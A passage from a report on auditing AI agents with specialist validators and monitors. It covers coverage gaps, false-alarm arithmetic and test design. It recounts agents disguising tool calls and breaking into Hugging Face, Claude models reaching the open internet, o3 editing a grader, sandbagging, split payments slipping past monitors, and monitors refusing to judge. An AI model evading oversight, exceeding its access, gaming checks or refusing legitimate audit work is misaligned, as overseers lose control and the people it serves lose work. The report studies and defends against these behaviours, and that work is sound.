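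The models were old, the newest being from the time of Claude Sonnet 4, and the conversations were short and synthetic. But the result fits BELLS-O's results on planted instructions, where general models did badly after being asked the wrong question. Telling a general monitor to look for "anything suspicious" won't necessarily make it check for everything.

### Faults that fall between validators

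A specialist validator's score on its own remit doesn't measure what happens in the cases it never receives. The earlier break-even calculation showed that the accuracy a router needs depends on how well the validators do outside their specialities. Some cases are also hard to route correctly because the agent's message is misleading. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) points out that a model can write a refusal while making the forbidden tool call. A router that used only the agent's message might then skip the validator for tool calls.

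Routing work to the right validator doesn't help if the fault lies in the connection between two domains. Suppose a supplier's note announces a new bank account. The document validator rates the note as polite and well-formed. The code validator confirms that the payment script uses the account in the supplier file. Neither detects that the agent changed the account in that file because of the note, without phoning the supplier to check.

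*G-CARB* (2026) includes a data-leak test set with 80 leaks and 240 harmless cases. In the leaks, private information reaches a public destination. In the harmless cases, the agent sends something public, reads private data without sending anything, or does both with no connection between them. If one validator checked only reads and another checked only sends, they would have little basis for telling the leaks from the harmless cases.

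A general monitor that reads the whole run has the evidence it needs, although earlier experiments found that monitors often do better with less to read. The company could instead select the input by transaction, so that one validator receives the note, the change to the supplier file and the script for the same payment. That validator would be specialised by task and would need access to several types of data.

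### Runs in which every step passes

If each run has 50 steps and one run in four contains a single harmful step, 0.5% of all steps are harmful. A validator that has to keep harmful steps below 1% would meet its target without catching anything, even though 25% of the runs did harm. In *G-CARB*'s experiments, a guard that saw only the current step kept the rate of harmful steps within its limit, but the average loss per run exceeded the limit. The tests were artificial and the researchers chose the rates of harm, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

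An agent can also spread a harmful action over several steps so that no single step looks harmful. In one pattern from *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, the agent defines the parts of a destructive command over several turns and runs it later. A validator that reads the whole run could catch this, but long runs cause other problems.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models as monitors of an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. The researchers inserted four kinds of fault:

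- a payment to a misspelt email address
- a payment to the wrong person
- a forbidden transfer of $9,500 split into three payments of $3,100
- spending from a budget that the user had ruled out

Researchers added unrelated email and file searches to lengthen the runs, some to more than 50,000 tokens, and made a harmless version of each. The monitors rated how suspicious each run was on a scale of 1 to 5. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, the standard monitors gave harmless runs higher scores than harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average difference between the two shrank to almost nothing in the longest runs, and changing the threshold can't fix either problem.

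Some monitors also refused to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any of the split-payment runs of up to 40,000 tokens and more than 80% of the longer ones. Yang and colleagues think it mistook the job for a request to help with money laundering. If a company's software treats a missing verdict as a pass, a refusal lets the payment through unchecked. The software should instead hold the payment or call another validator.

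A two-stage design, similar to the one that copied out suspicious passages, gave much better results. The first model lists the relevant facts in neutral language, and the second scores only that list, called a ledger. In the longest runs, harmful versions scored more than 1.5 points above harmless ones for most of the faults. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder faults. The neutral language also sometimes hid the fact that the agent had split a payment, because the ledger listed only ordinary-looking transfers.

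This comparison overstates how much the ledger helps. Yang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for extracting the facts about each kind of fault, while the standard monitor had to look for suspicious behaviour in general. Under the monitor's instructions, actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious, which would excuse some of the faults. As in Xu's experiment, part of the improvement probably comes from naming what to check. The models were from the Claude 3.5 to 4.5 families, so 30,000 tokens may not be the limit for current models.

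Ordinary code may detect split payments better than either kind of monitor. A program that adds up each supplier's payments over a week works equally well on long and short records.

### Faults that one run can't reveal

Some faults don't show even in a complete, short record of a single run. Suppose the agent quotes a price of £200 in an email to one supplier. The price could come from that supplier's own contract or from a competitor's confidential offer. If both would plausibly be £200, a validator that reads only the email can't tell the difference. Xu expresses this limit as

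balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the records of harmless and harmful runs differ. It is 0 when the two kinds of record are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap. At 0, no validator that reads one record can do better than guessing, however capable it is. All nine models scored about 50% in that case.

Telling the models to imagine a second run didn't help either; they scored 50.4%. Actually running the request again with the other customer's data changed, and giving the models a rule for comparing the two answers, raised the score to 90.0%. The purchasing company could similarly change the competitor's offer in a test copy and run the request again. If the price in the email changes too, the agent is leaking the competitor's offer. The company can use this test only if it can repeat the run safely, and the test roughly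 doubles the cost of each run it checks.

### Incomplete records

A validator that reads only part of a record can give a confident verdict on the rest without detecting that anything is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example from outside agent auditing. A company that provides verification infrastructure kept a register of 3,413 public web addresses, which it read 4,734 times in total. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of their content. At 74 of these, the software stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. The content at the other eight exceeded the limit once the software decompressed it.

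Securing the record better wouldn't have solved this problem, because the software can compute a correct digital fingerprint of a truncated page, sign it and have an outsider witness it, and the result is still evidence about only part of the page. Simple completeness checks, such as comparing lengths, can fail too. Of 298 pages whose fingerprint changed between readings, 294 had the same length as before. In the purchasing agent's case, replacing one bank account number with another would also leave an invoice's length unchanged.

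Ghanem and Al-Bander adopted the provider's proposed rule that every important record should include its scope, meaning whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what was left out and why. Here is an invented example for the purchasing agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Did the reading finish? | No, it stopped after page 1 of 3 on two receipts |
| Population | All delivery receipts from 1 to 31 October |
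| Exclusions | Twelve receipts from the northern warehouse, because its scanner was broken |

A validator could use this record to check the receipts that the software read in full, but not to conclude that every invoice in October matched its delivery. If a record has no declared scope, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that was observed. The auditor also reports what share of the audit's important records have a declared scope. Declaring scope takes little effort, but it can't recover missing data, and it depends on the recording software detecting that it stopped early.

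Auditing with a specialised validator also relies on accurate records. In the July 2026 incident, agents disguised some of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, however, none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors read.

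### Activity that no validator reads

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a clear case of a company having monitors but not running them where it needed them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

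OpenAI was already using monitors to read agents' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the internal cybersecurity evaluations where the break-in began. Its estimate of more than a day's warning is for the monitoring system it was using in late August. OpenAI had also improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour for its reviews after the incident, so the monitors of early July might not have done as well.

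OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without filters blocking them. But a monitor that only raises alerts doesn't block anything, so a company can test an agent without restrictions and still audit the runs. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent mistake would be to switch off the validators for a test and forget that the test version can still email real suppliers.

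An alert might not have been enough. On 27 June, a separate security tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents also shared discoveries and divided up work across runs that should have been separate, so a validator reading one run at a time might have missed how far the activity had spread.

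Monitoring can also fail without anyone deciding to switch it off. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a safety package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded, without any warning, and a general monitor can fail in the same way. A list of installed validators would have shown the package as present, so the company needs to count the runs each validator actually scored and compare that count with the total number of runs.

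### Mapping the coverage

A company can find gaps in its validators' coverage by making a table with a row for each kind of fault and a column for each validator, then adding how often each fault occurs and how much it costs. In the following invented example, the purchasing agent completes 5,000 runs a year, and 100 of them contain one fault each. Each percentage is the share of faults a validator detects among the cases that reach it.

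| Fault | Faults a year | Average loss | Payments validator | Code validator | Email validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's note treated as approval | 30 | £1,000 | 95% | – | – |
| Script that pays twice | 20 | £1,000 | – | 95% | – |
| Competitor's prices in an email | 10 | £2,000 | – | – | 95% |
| Payment split to avoid the limit | 10 | £6,000 | – | – | – |
| Required step left undone | 20 | £1,000 | – | – | – |
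| Any fault on the test system | 10 | £3,000 | – | – | – |

Suppose the router sends 90% of the faults in the top three rows to the right validator, and the other validators catch none of them. For each kind of fault, let f be its frequency, c the share that reaches the right validator and d that validator's detection rate. The overall detection rate is

Σ(f × c × d) / Σf = 60 × 0.9 × 0.95 / 100 = 51%.

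Multiplying each f by the average loss weights the result by harm. The top three rows account for £70,000 of the £180,000 in losses, and the system catches faults worth £59,850, or 33% of the total. Although each validator scores 95% on its own remit, together they miss half the faults, which account for two-thirds of the losses.

The map also shows which improvements would help most. Even if all three validators were perfect, they would catch fewer than three more faults a year. A simple program that caught 90% of split payments would catch nine more a year and raise the share of losses covered from 33% to 63%.

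The frequencies are hard to fill in because a company mostly knows about the faults it has caught. The table will therefore tend to understate how often faults occur in the rows without a validator. The company also can't add a row for a fault that nobody has thought of.

### A general monitor behind the specialists

One remedy is to have a general monitor read every run after the specialists have finished. Suppose it reads everything except the test system and catches half of the faults that the specialists miss there. It would find about 19 more faults, bringing the total to 71 out of 100. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, it would also raise up to 49 false alarms a year. Running it on the test system as well would catch about five more faults.

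The estimate that a general monitor would catch half is a rough guess. It is close to the best existing model's result on missing steps, but the general monitor may share the specialists' blind spots. The monitor also needs a list of required steps and common faults and, for long runs, a ledger or something similar.

This setup costs more than either approach alone, because the company pays for both the specialists and a large model that reads every run. It could save money by checking only a random sample of the low-value runs, but it would miss faults in the rest. The sample would still help it find rows missing from the map.

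### Abstaining and overlapping

Validators could also decline to judge unfamiliar cases and pass them to a person. This would help with misrouted cases and missing documents. If validators passed on 5% of the 5,000 runs, and a person spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 42 hours a year.

Models may not abstain when they should. When one record couldn't reveal the answer, Xu gave monitors the option of answering that they couldn't verify it, but they used it only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless cases. These were prompted general models, so a validator trained to abstain might do better. Gleipnir can't abstain because it returns only a probability. It is safer to have code first check that the order, receipt and approval record are all present, and send the case to a person if any are missing.

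When validators have overlapping remits, fewer faults go unchecked, but each validator has to judge things that vary even when nothing is wrong. Xu tested this with monitors that compared two runs of the same request. The monitors compared only the value the user had asked for under a narrow rule, and the whole reply under a broad one.

| Rule | Leaks in the requested value caught | Leaks elsewhere in the reply caught | Harmless cases flagged |
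|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Xu also derives a condition for when it is worth comparing one more part of the reply. Let P be the share of leaks that the rule already covers, p the share that occur in the new part, and q how often that part changes for innocent reasons. Adding it improves balanced accuracy only if

p(1 − q) / q > P.

Suppose a validator covers 80% of leaks, and the company wants to add a field that contains another 10%. If the field changes for harmless reasons in 5% of runs, the left side is 0.1 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 1.9, which is more than 0.8, so adding the field helps. If it changes in 20% of runs, the left side is 0.4, and adding it makes the validator worse. The formula assumes that the parts vary independently and gives equal weight to the detection rate and the false-positive rate. A company with few faulty runs would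 usually want a stricter condition.

### Random human audits

People can find faults that no validator was trained to detect, provided that they don't choose which runs to audit by the validators' scores. Ferrao and Kumar describe a common design from research on controlling untrusted agents, in which people audit the actions that a monitor rates as most suspicious. This makes good use of their time when the monitor works, but they will rarely see a kind of fault that it scores low. Some of the actions they audit should therefore be chosen at random.

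Suppose staff audit 300 of the 5,000 runs, or 6%. Each of the 20 runs with a missing step has a 6% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. If the auditors notice only half of the missing steps in the runs they check, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 46%. At half an hour per run, the audit takes 150 hours.

That is a lot of work to catch roughly one fault directly. The audit is worthwhile mainly because one discovery can lead to a new row on the map and a check for every future run. The company can improve its chances of finding faults by sampling more heavily from runs that move large sums or use new tools, as long as every run has some chance of selection. Audits don't help with runs that leave no record, so the sample has to come from a complete list of runs and not from the validators' logs.

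### Blocking what no validator covers

The strictest remedy is to stop the agent from doing anything that no validator covers. If no validator checks changes to suppliers' bank details, the agent can't make them. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the incident, and now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra-class models, the rule covers every use with tools. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff don't respond to an alert.

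Blocking actions that no validator covers causes delays. In late August, OpenAI reported that some research work was only slowly resuming under the new controls and that other work still needed upgrades. A purchasing company would have to wait for a validator before giving its agent a new tool, and staff would soon ask for exceptions. Someone must also decide what counts as covered. For example, a payments validator may receive every transfer but be poor at spotting split ones.

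Blocking actions can't stop the agent from skipping a step, because there is no action to block. The company could instead refuse to close a run until code confirms that the supplier's temporary access is gone. Where code can't check the step, a validator could remind the agent to do it. Feng and colleagues tried something like this, using the smaller version of their guard to help a coding agent. The share of tasks the agent completed both correctly and securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%.

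## How are validators tested, and how far can their findings be trusted?

Even if a validator covers the right faults, nearly all of its alarms can be false, because most runs are harmless. Suppose that out of a million runs, 1,000 (0.1%) are faulty and 999,000 are harmless. A validator with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% correctly flags 950 runs and wrongly flags 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

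In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Statisticians call this share precision. Throughout the table, b is 0.1%, d is 95%, and a person is assumed to spend ten minutes on each alarm.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% | 8,483 |
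| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% | 1,823 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% | 325 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90.5% | 175 |

Better detection would hardly help. At a false-positive rate of 5%, even if a validator caught every fault, only 2.0% of its alarms would be right. A company usually lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, which makes the validator miss more faults. Gleipnir 27B caught 87.4% of harmful trajectories at a false-positive rate of 1%, so at this base rate about 8% of its alarms would be right.

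It also takes a lot of test runs to establish that a false-positive rate is this low. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, gives a formula for tests that go perfectly. If a validator raises no false alarm in n independent harmless runs, its true false-positive rate is, with 95% confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Twelve clean runs only show that the false-alarm rate is below about 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Variants of the same case don't count as independent runs. If the company draws the 3,000 runs from real traffic, about three of them will be faulty at this base rate, so someone has to check each flagged run before counting it as a false alarm.

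By the same arithmetic, a validator that catches all 20 faults in a test may still miss up to about 14% of similar faults.

### Measuring how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson's study of October 2026 is one of the few that tested auditors on human-labeled agent trajectories. The trajectories come from MALT, a collection METR built from agents' attempts at its benchmark tasks. Hall and Thompson reran METR's earlier test with its original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All five are general models given instructions, so the results don't cover trained validators.

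One kind of misbehaviour was reward hacking. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program to solve a contest problem. It found that it shared a software library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. All the auditors flagged this run. The other kind was sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do, for example to avoid being classed as dangerous. Most of the sandbagging cases were artificial. Researchers instructed a model to sabotage its task, then edited the instruction out of its reasoning.

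The strongest auditors detect nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, but with a false-positive rate of 5%, as in the first row of the table above. If one run in a thousand involved sandbagging, only about 1.6% of the alarms would be correct.

Hall and Thompson don't think the models they tested are feasible where a company has to catch nearly every case, because false alarms multiply as the auditor gets stricter. They do consider the same models extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

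An estimate of this kind can correct for false alarms without anyone finding out which alarms are false. If the validator flags a share m of all runs, then

b = (m − f) / (d − f).

Suppose 10% of runs involve cheating, d is 95% and f is 5%. The validator flags 14% of runs, and the formula returns 10%. If the company wrongly measured f as 4.9%, it would get 10.1%, which is close enough for most purposes.

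The correction becomes unreliable when misbehaviour is rare. In the example of a million runs, the validator flags 5.09% of them. If f is 5%, the formula correctly gives a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%. If f is 4.9%, it gives 0.21%, and if f is 5.1%, it gives a negative number. So a validator with a 5% false-positive rate can measure a common problem well, but to measure a rare one, the company would need to know the false-positive rate far more precisely than most tests can establish.

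Comparing two versions of an agent is easier. If the validator's false-positive rate is the same for both, any difference in the share of flagged runs comes from a difference in misbehaviour. But a new version may write differently, and that alone could change how often the validator wrongly flags it.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 produced no results because they refused to code the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the studies would be comparable. A company that upgrades its general monitor to a newer model could have the same problem, so it should test for refusals before it switches.

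### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic has carried out a real audit with an extremely low base rate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

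The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It had used an AI agent to search for the transcripts to scan, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, leaving 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

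At this scale, even the second stage needs a very low false-positive rate. To leave people with only 100 false alarms out of 9.2 million transcripts, Claude could wrongly flag at most one in 92,000.

The clean result is limited evidence that the scan missed nothing. Finding all four known incidents is a useful check, but by the formula above it only shows that the detection rate for such incidents is higher than about 47%. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they probably resemble one another more than they resemble any incidents the scan missed. Claude was also reviewing Claude's own transcripts, so the reviewer and the agent may share blind spots.

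### METR's AI-assisted investigation

An audit that explains what happened is harder to test than one that returns a verdict, because there is no reference answer to check the explanation against. METR faced this problem when it investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The 1,300 or so transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to Semafor. OpenAI supplied $400,000 in API credits for the AI analysis, or around $300 per transcript. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They often directed teams of other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

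METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on their message board. Here the auditor made a mistake similar to that of the purchasing agent, which treated a supplier's note as its employer's approval.

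The analysing agents also made simpler errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Spot checks were difficult because both the transcripts and the analysis were hard to follow without a lot of context.

The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model. The investigators saw no specific case of lying, but weren't confident they would have caught one.

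Better prompts helped somewhat, but METR still believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Nobody had enough time, though, and METR says that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible.

Fortune (2026) reports similar criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, and argues that it casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to monitor its models' reasoning with other models. That seems only partly right, because deciding whether one run needs a person's attention is a much narrower job than reconstructing how 1,200 agents worked together over several days. A monitor can be useful even if it can't explain the case well. But charitable readings are a problem for monitoring too. A validator that accepts the agent's account of events will give a harmful run a low score, so nobody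 will look at it.

METR's more convincing checks used small samples with known answers. The team picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also had to reconstruct the time of every action, and tested their method on 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. The purchasing company could similarly pick 100 payments from its bank statement and trace each one to a run in the audit's records.

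### Severity scores and thresholds

Many validators rate how serious a fault is, and a company then reviews everything above some score. In a study of 2,904 coding-agent trajectories, Apollo Research tested how well such ratings are calibrated.

It used rank correlation, which shows whether a model puts the cases in the right order, and mean absolute error, which shows how far the model's scores are from the reference scores on average. A validator can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If it rated every fault two points too low, its rank correlation would still be a perfect 1, but a company that reviewed only faults rated 8 or higher would miss those that should have been rated 8 or 9.

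Two of Apollo Research's examples show how much the choice of model matters. The first is the unauthorised production run described earlier. In the second, an agent saved a website token to a file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public.

| Model | Production run (reference score 8) | Public token (reference score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
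| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7, a company using GPT-5.4 would review the right case and skip the other. If it replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.8 and kept the threshold, it would review neither. Lowering the threshold to 5 would fix that. No threshold would separate the two cases with GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6, because each model gave both cases the same score.

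These are only two cases, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were among the best judges over the whole dataset. Still, both cases are a good reason to set the threshold again whenever the model or its instructions change.

The reference scores remain a weak point because they also came from language models. Those models had the advantage of being told which fault had been inserted, and Apollo's researchers adjusted the process until they agreed with its results in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. Still, the two strongest judges, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, agreed with each other more closely (a rank correlation of 0.93) than any model agreed with the reference. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that either is right. Only 45 of the trajectories had the highest severity, 10, so the study also provides little evidence about the most severe faults.

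### Test data that a validator recognises

Because real faults are rare, developers often have a language model write the test cases. Waibl and colleagues found a problem with this while building BELLS-O. In the first round, a small model made by Mistral detected about 97% of the harmful material and outperformed the others by a wide margin. This was suspicious because the team had used a modified Mistral model to write the synthetic test cases.

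They suspected that the text contained regular patterns in how a model writes that related models can pick up. So they had an unrelated model reword the 380 synthetic requests and ran the test again. The Mistral model's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. If the rewording had only made the requests harder, the other systems' scores should have dropped too.

The team reworded only 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests, so the three-point drop is around 9 points when calculated over those alone. In a test made up entirely of synthetic cases, the advantage could be that large, which is more than the gap between many of the leading systems.

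The rewording seems to have worked, since the Mistral models no longer had an unusual advantage on synthetic cases. Waibl and colleagues inferred this from the scores and didn't directly test whether the fingerprint was gone.

This evidence comes from content filters. Nobody has measured the effect for validators that audit agents, where it could easily be worse. If one model writes both the training and the test trajectories, a validator may learn to recognise how that model writes a harmful run instead of what makes the run harmful. Even when the sessions are real, as in Apollo Research's study, a language model edits in the fault, and the edit may stand out from the surrounding text. The purchasing company could check for this by having the same model insert harmless changes into other runs. A validator that flags those is probably reacting to the edit.

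### What a validator adds to ordinary code

A validator can also look good because it is credited with finding faults that something simpler has already found. Ahmadi Achachlouei raises this problem for banks, where AI agents could help staff check the statistical models used to decide who can borrow. If a bank compares the agents with its old manual process, it also credits them with the effects of everything else that changed at the same time, including digital records and automatic tests.

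The proposed solution is to compare three set-ups: the manual process, a workflow of fixed automatic checks with no language model, and the same workflow with one validator agent added. The validator gets credit for detection only when it finds a fault that the automatic checks didn't report. In the purchasing example, the checks already report that the company received 36 pumps and the invoice is for 40, so the validator gets no credit for repeating this. It would get credit for working out that the supplier's note isn't a valid approval.

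To show that the scoring matters, Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote six versions of a small credit-scoring model, with five faults in total. The automatic checks report three of them. One of the other two is a developer's note that calls the model's predictions acceptable, although the model predicted 20 defaults in one group of customers and 45 occurred. Ahmadi Achachlouei then scored five scripted sets of answers.

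| Scripted behaviour | Faults found (of 5) | New faults found (of 2) | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats what the automatic checks report | 3 | 0 | None |
| Asks for more evidence every time | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary requests |
| Reports every difference as a fault | 3 | 0 | 9 of 14 harmless differences reported |
| Believes whatever the developer wrote | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 false statements accepted |

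By the usual measure, the last four behaviours are equally good, with three faults out of five. None of them found anything new.

When an agent finds a fault that code could have caught, the bank adds a check for it to the automatic workflow and gives the agent a one-off credit. From then on, the agent has to beat the improved workflow. After one such round, the script that only repeats the automatic checks found four faults instead of three, even though the script itself hadn't changed, so the usual measure can be misleading.

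Finding new faults still doesn't make an agent worth its price. The study sets the break-even point at

h = (C/N + c) / r

hours saved per job, where C is the fixed cost, N the number of jobs, c the extra cost of each job apart from staff time, and r the hourly cost of staff. With C at $100,000, c at $100 and r at $150, an agent has to save 14 hours per job over 50 jobs, or about 67 hours over ten. The time that people spend checking the agent's work and its false alarms counts against the saving.

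Under these rules, a missing answer counts as a miss, so the two Claude models that refused to audit METR's logs would have a detection rate of zero. BELLS-O excluded answers without a verdict, which favors systems that often fail to respond, even though a fault that gets no verdict remains in a company's books.

The study also reports that earlier versions of the test passed all of their own checks despite containing nine defects. In one, a comparison never ran the program it was supposed to test, so the program always passed. In another, a tool that should have detected tampering repaired the altered file without reporting it. Hints in the wording of a case also gave away the answer. The current version rejects 16 deliberately broken copies that recreate these defects, but three reworded hints still passed all 64 checks.

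No one has run the test on a real agent yet, so it provides no evidence of how much agents or validators add. Its scoring rules are still useful, and most of the studies in the earlier sections don't follow them. Those studies report how many faults a validator finds, but rarely how many of those faults a short program would have found.

### From a flag to a person's decision

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, examined how AI companies monitor the agents that their own staff use. Its paper, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, found published information from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders can't use this information to judge how well either company's monitoring works overall.

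Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to show the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of them reach a human reviewer.

That gap could be large. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its runs, the monitor flags 95% of the attacks in those runs, later filters keep 60% of the flagged attacks, and reviewers recognise 70% of the remaining attacks as serious. The company could truthfully report a 95% detection rate for its monitor, but only about 36% of all attacks would lead to action.

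OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. For example, suppose there are 100 harmful runs and employees spot the ten most blatant. A monitor that flags those ten and 20 of the others scores 100% on this measure but detects only 30% of the harmful runs.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, which is probably the hardest recommendation to follow because companies have few real attacks to compare them with.

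An outside reviewer can see more than the public can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on the risk that its models are misaligned, and an appendix on internal monitoring and how the company evaluates it. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can hardly be considered independent. Anthropic went to METR for a human review.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report and didn't test the monitors, so they would have had little chance of noticing if the report had overstated how well the monitors work.

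Jurkovic and colleagues began their engagement before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they didn't have the level of access the announcement describes. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions. A critical review published under those terms is fairly credible, but a favourable one would be less so because readers couldn't know whether the company had blocked others.

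### Testing several specialists together

Everything so far applies to a single validator. A company that uses a set of specialists has to test the whole system, because the test results for the separate parts can't be added together to give a result for the system. It has to run the same cases through everything, including the ordinary code, the router and the people who read the alarms, and count the results once per run.

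Testing the validators together can save work. To show that their combined false-positive rate is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 harmless runs that raise no alarm. If it tested ten validators separately and wanted the same guarantee from the sum of their rates, it would have to show that each rate is below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 such runs per validator.

The test also has to reproduce the mix of cases each validator will receive, because routing changes the base rate of faults. Suppose the code validator receives 20,000 runs a year, of which 400 are faulty, and the email validator receives 500,000, of which 100 are faulty. If both have a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 66% of the code validator's alarms are correct, but fewer than 2% of the email validator's are. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and harmless cases, the two would look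 identical. The email validator needs a much higher threshold or a second stage of checking.

Scores from different specialists may not be comparable either. Staff who read the highest-rated alarms first may never get to a serious leak if the email validator rates everything two points lower than the payments validator. Apollo Research wrote its instructions so that a given score would mean similar harm for all five kinds of fault it tested. Even so, a single model's average error varied by up to about 0.9 points between kinds, with deletions the easiest to rate and ignored instructions the hardest for most models. Separately trained validators could easily differ more. To check, the company can have people rate a sample of each validator's alarms on one common scale.

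Apollo's models were also given the kind of fault to look for in each case, which amounts to assuming perfect routing. A test of a whole set of validators can't provide this information, and it should include runs with two faults, runs with a fault that no specialist covers, and runs that look as if they belong to the wrong specialist.

The bank study's rule about credit also works well for a set of validators. Suppose the company plants 100 faults in test runs, and ordinary code finds 40 of them. The payments validator finds 50, but code had already found 38 of those. The script validator finds 30, of which code had already found 5. The two validators' remaining finds don't overlap, so the whole system catches 40 + 12 + 25 = 77 faults. It would catch 65 without the payments validator and 52 without the script validator, so the script validator contributes about twice as much despite its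 lower detection rate.

Someone should also break the system on purpose, as the bank study did with its 16 faulty copies. The company could unload one validator, make another refuse to answer, or have the router send every case to the same place, and then check whether its tests detect the fault. If the system still passes with the email validator switched off, the tests weren't checking for leaks.

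These tests need repeating more often than tests of a single validator, since any change to the agent, the router or one specialist can affect the rest. A new payments validator may catch more faults than the old one and still make the system worse if it now misses faults that no other validator catches.
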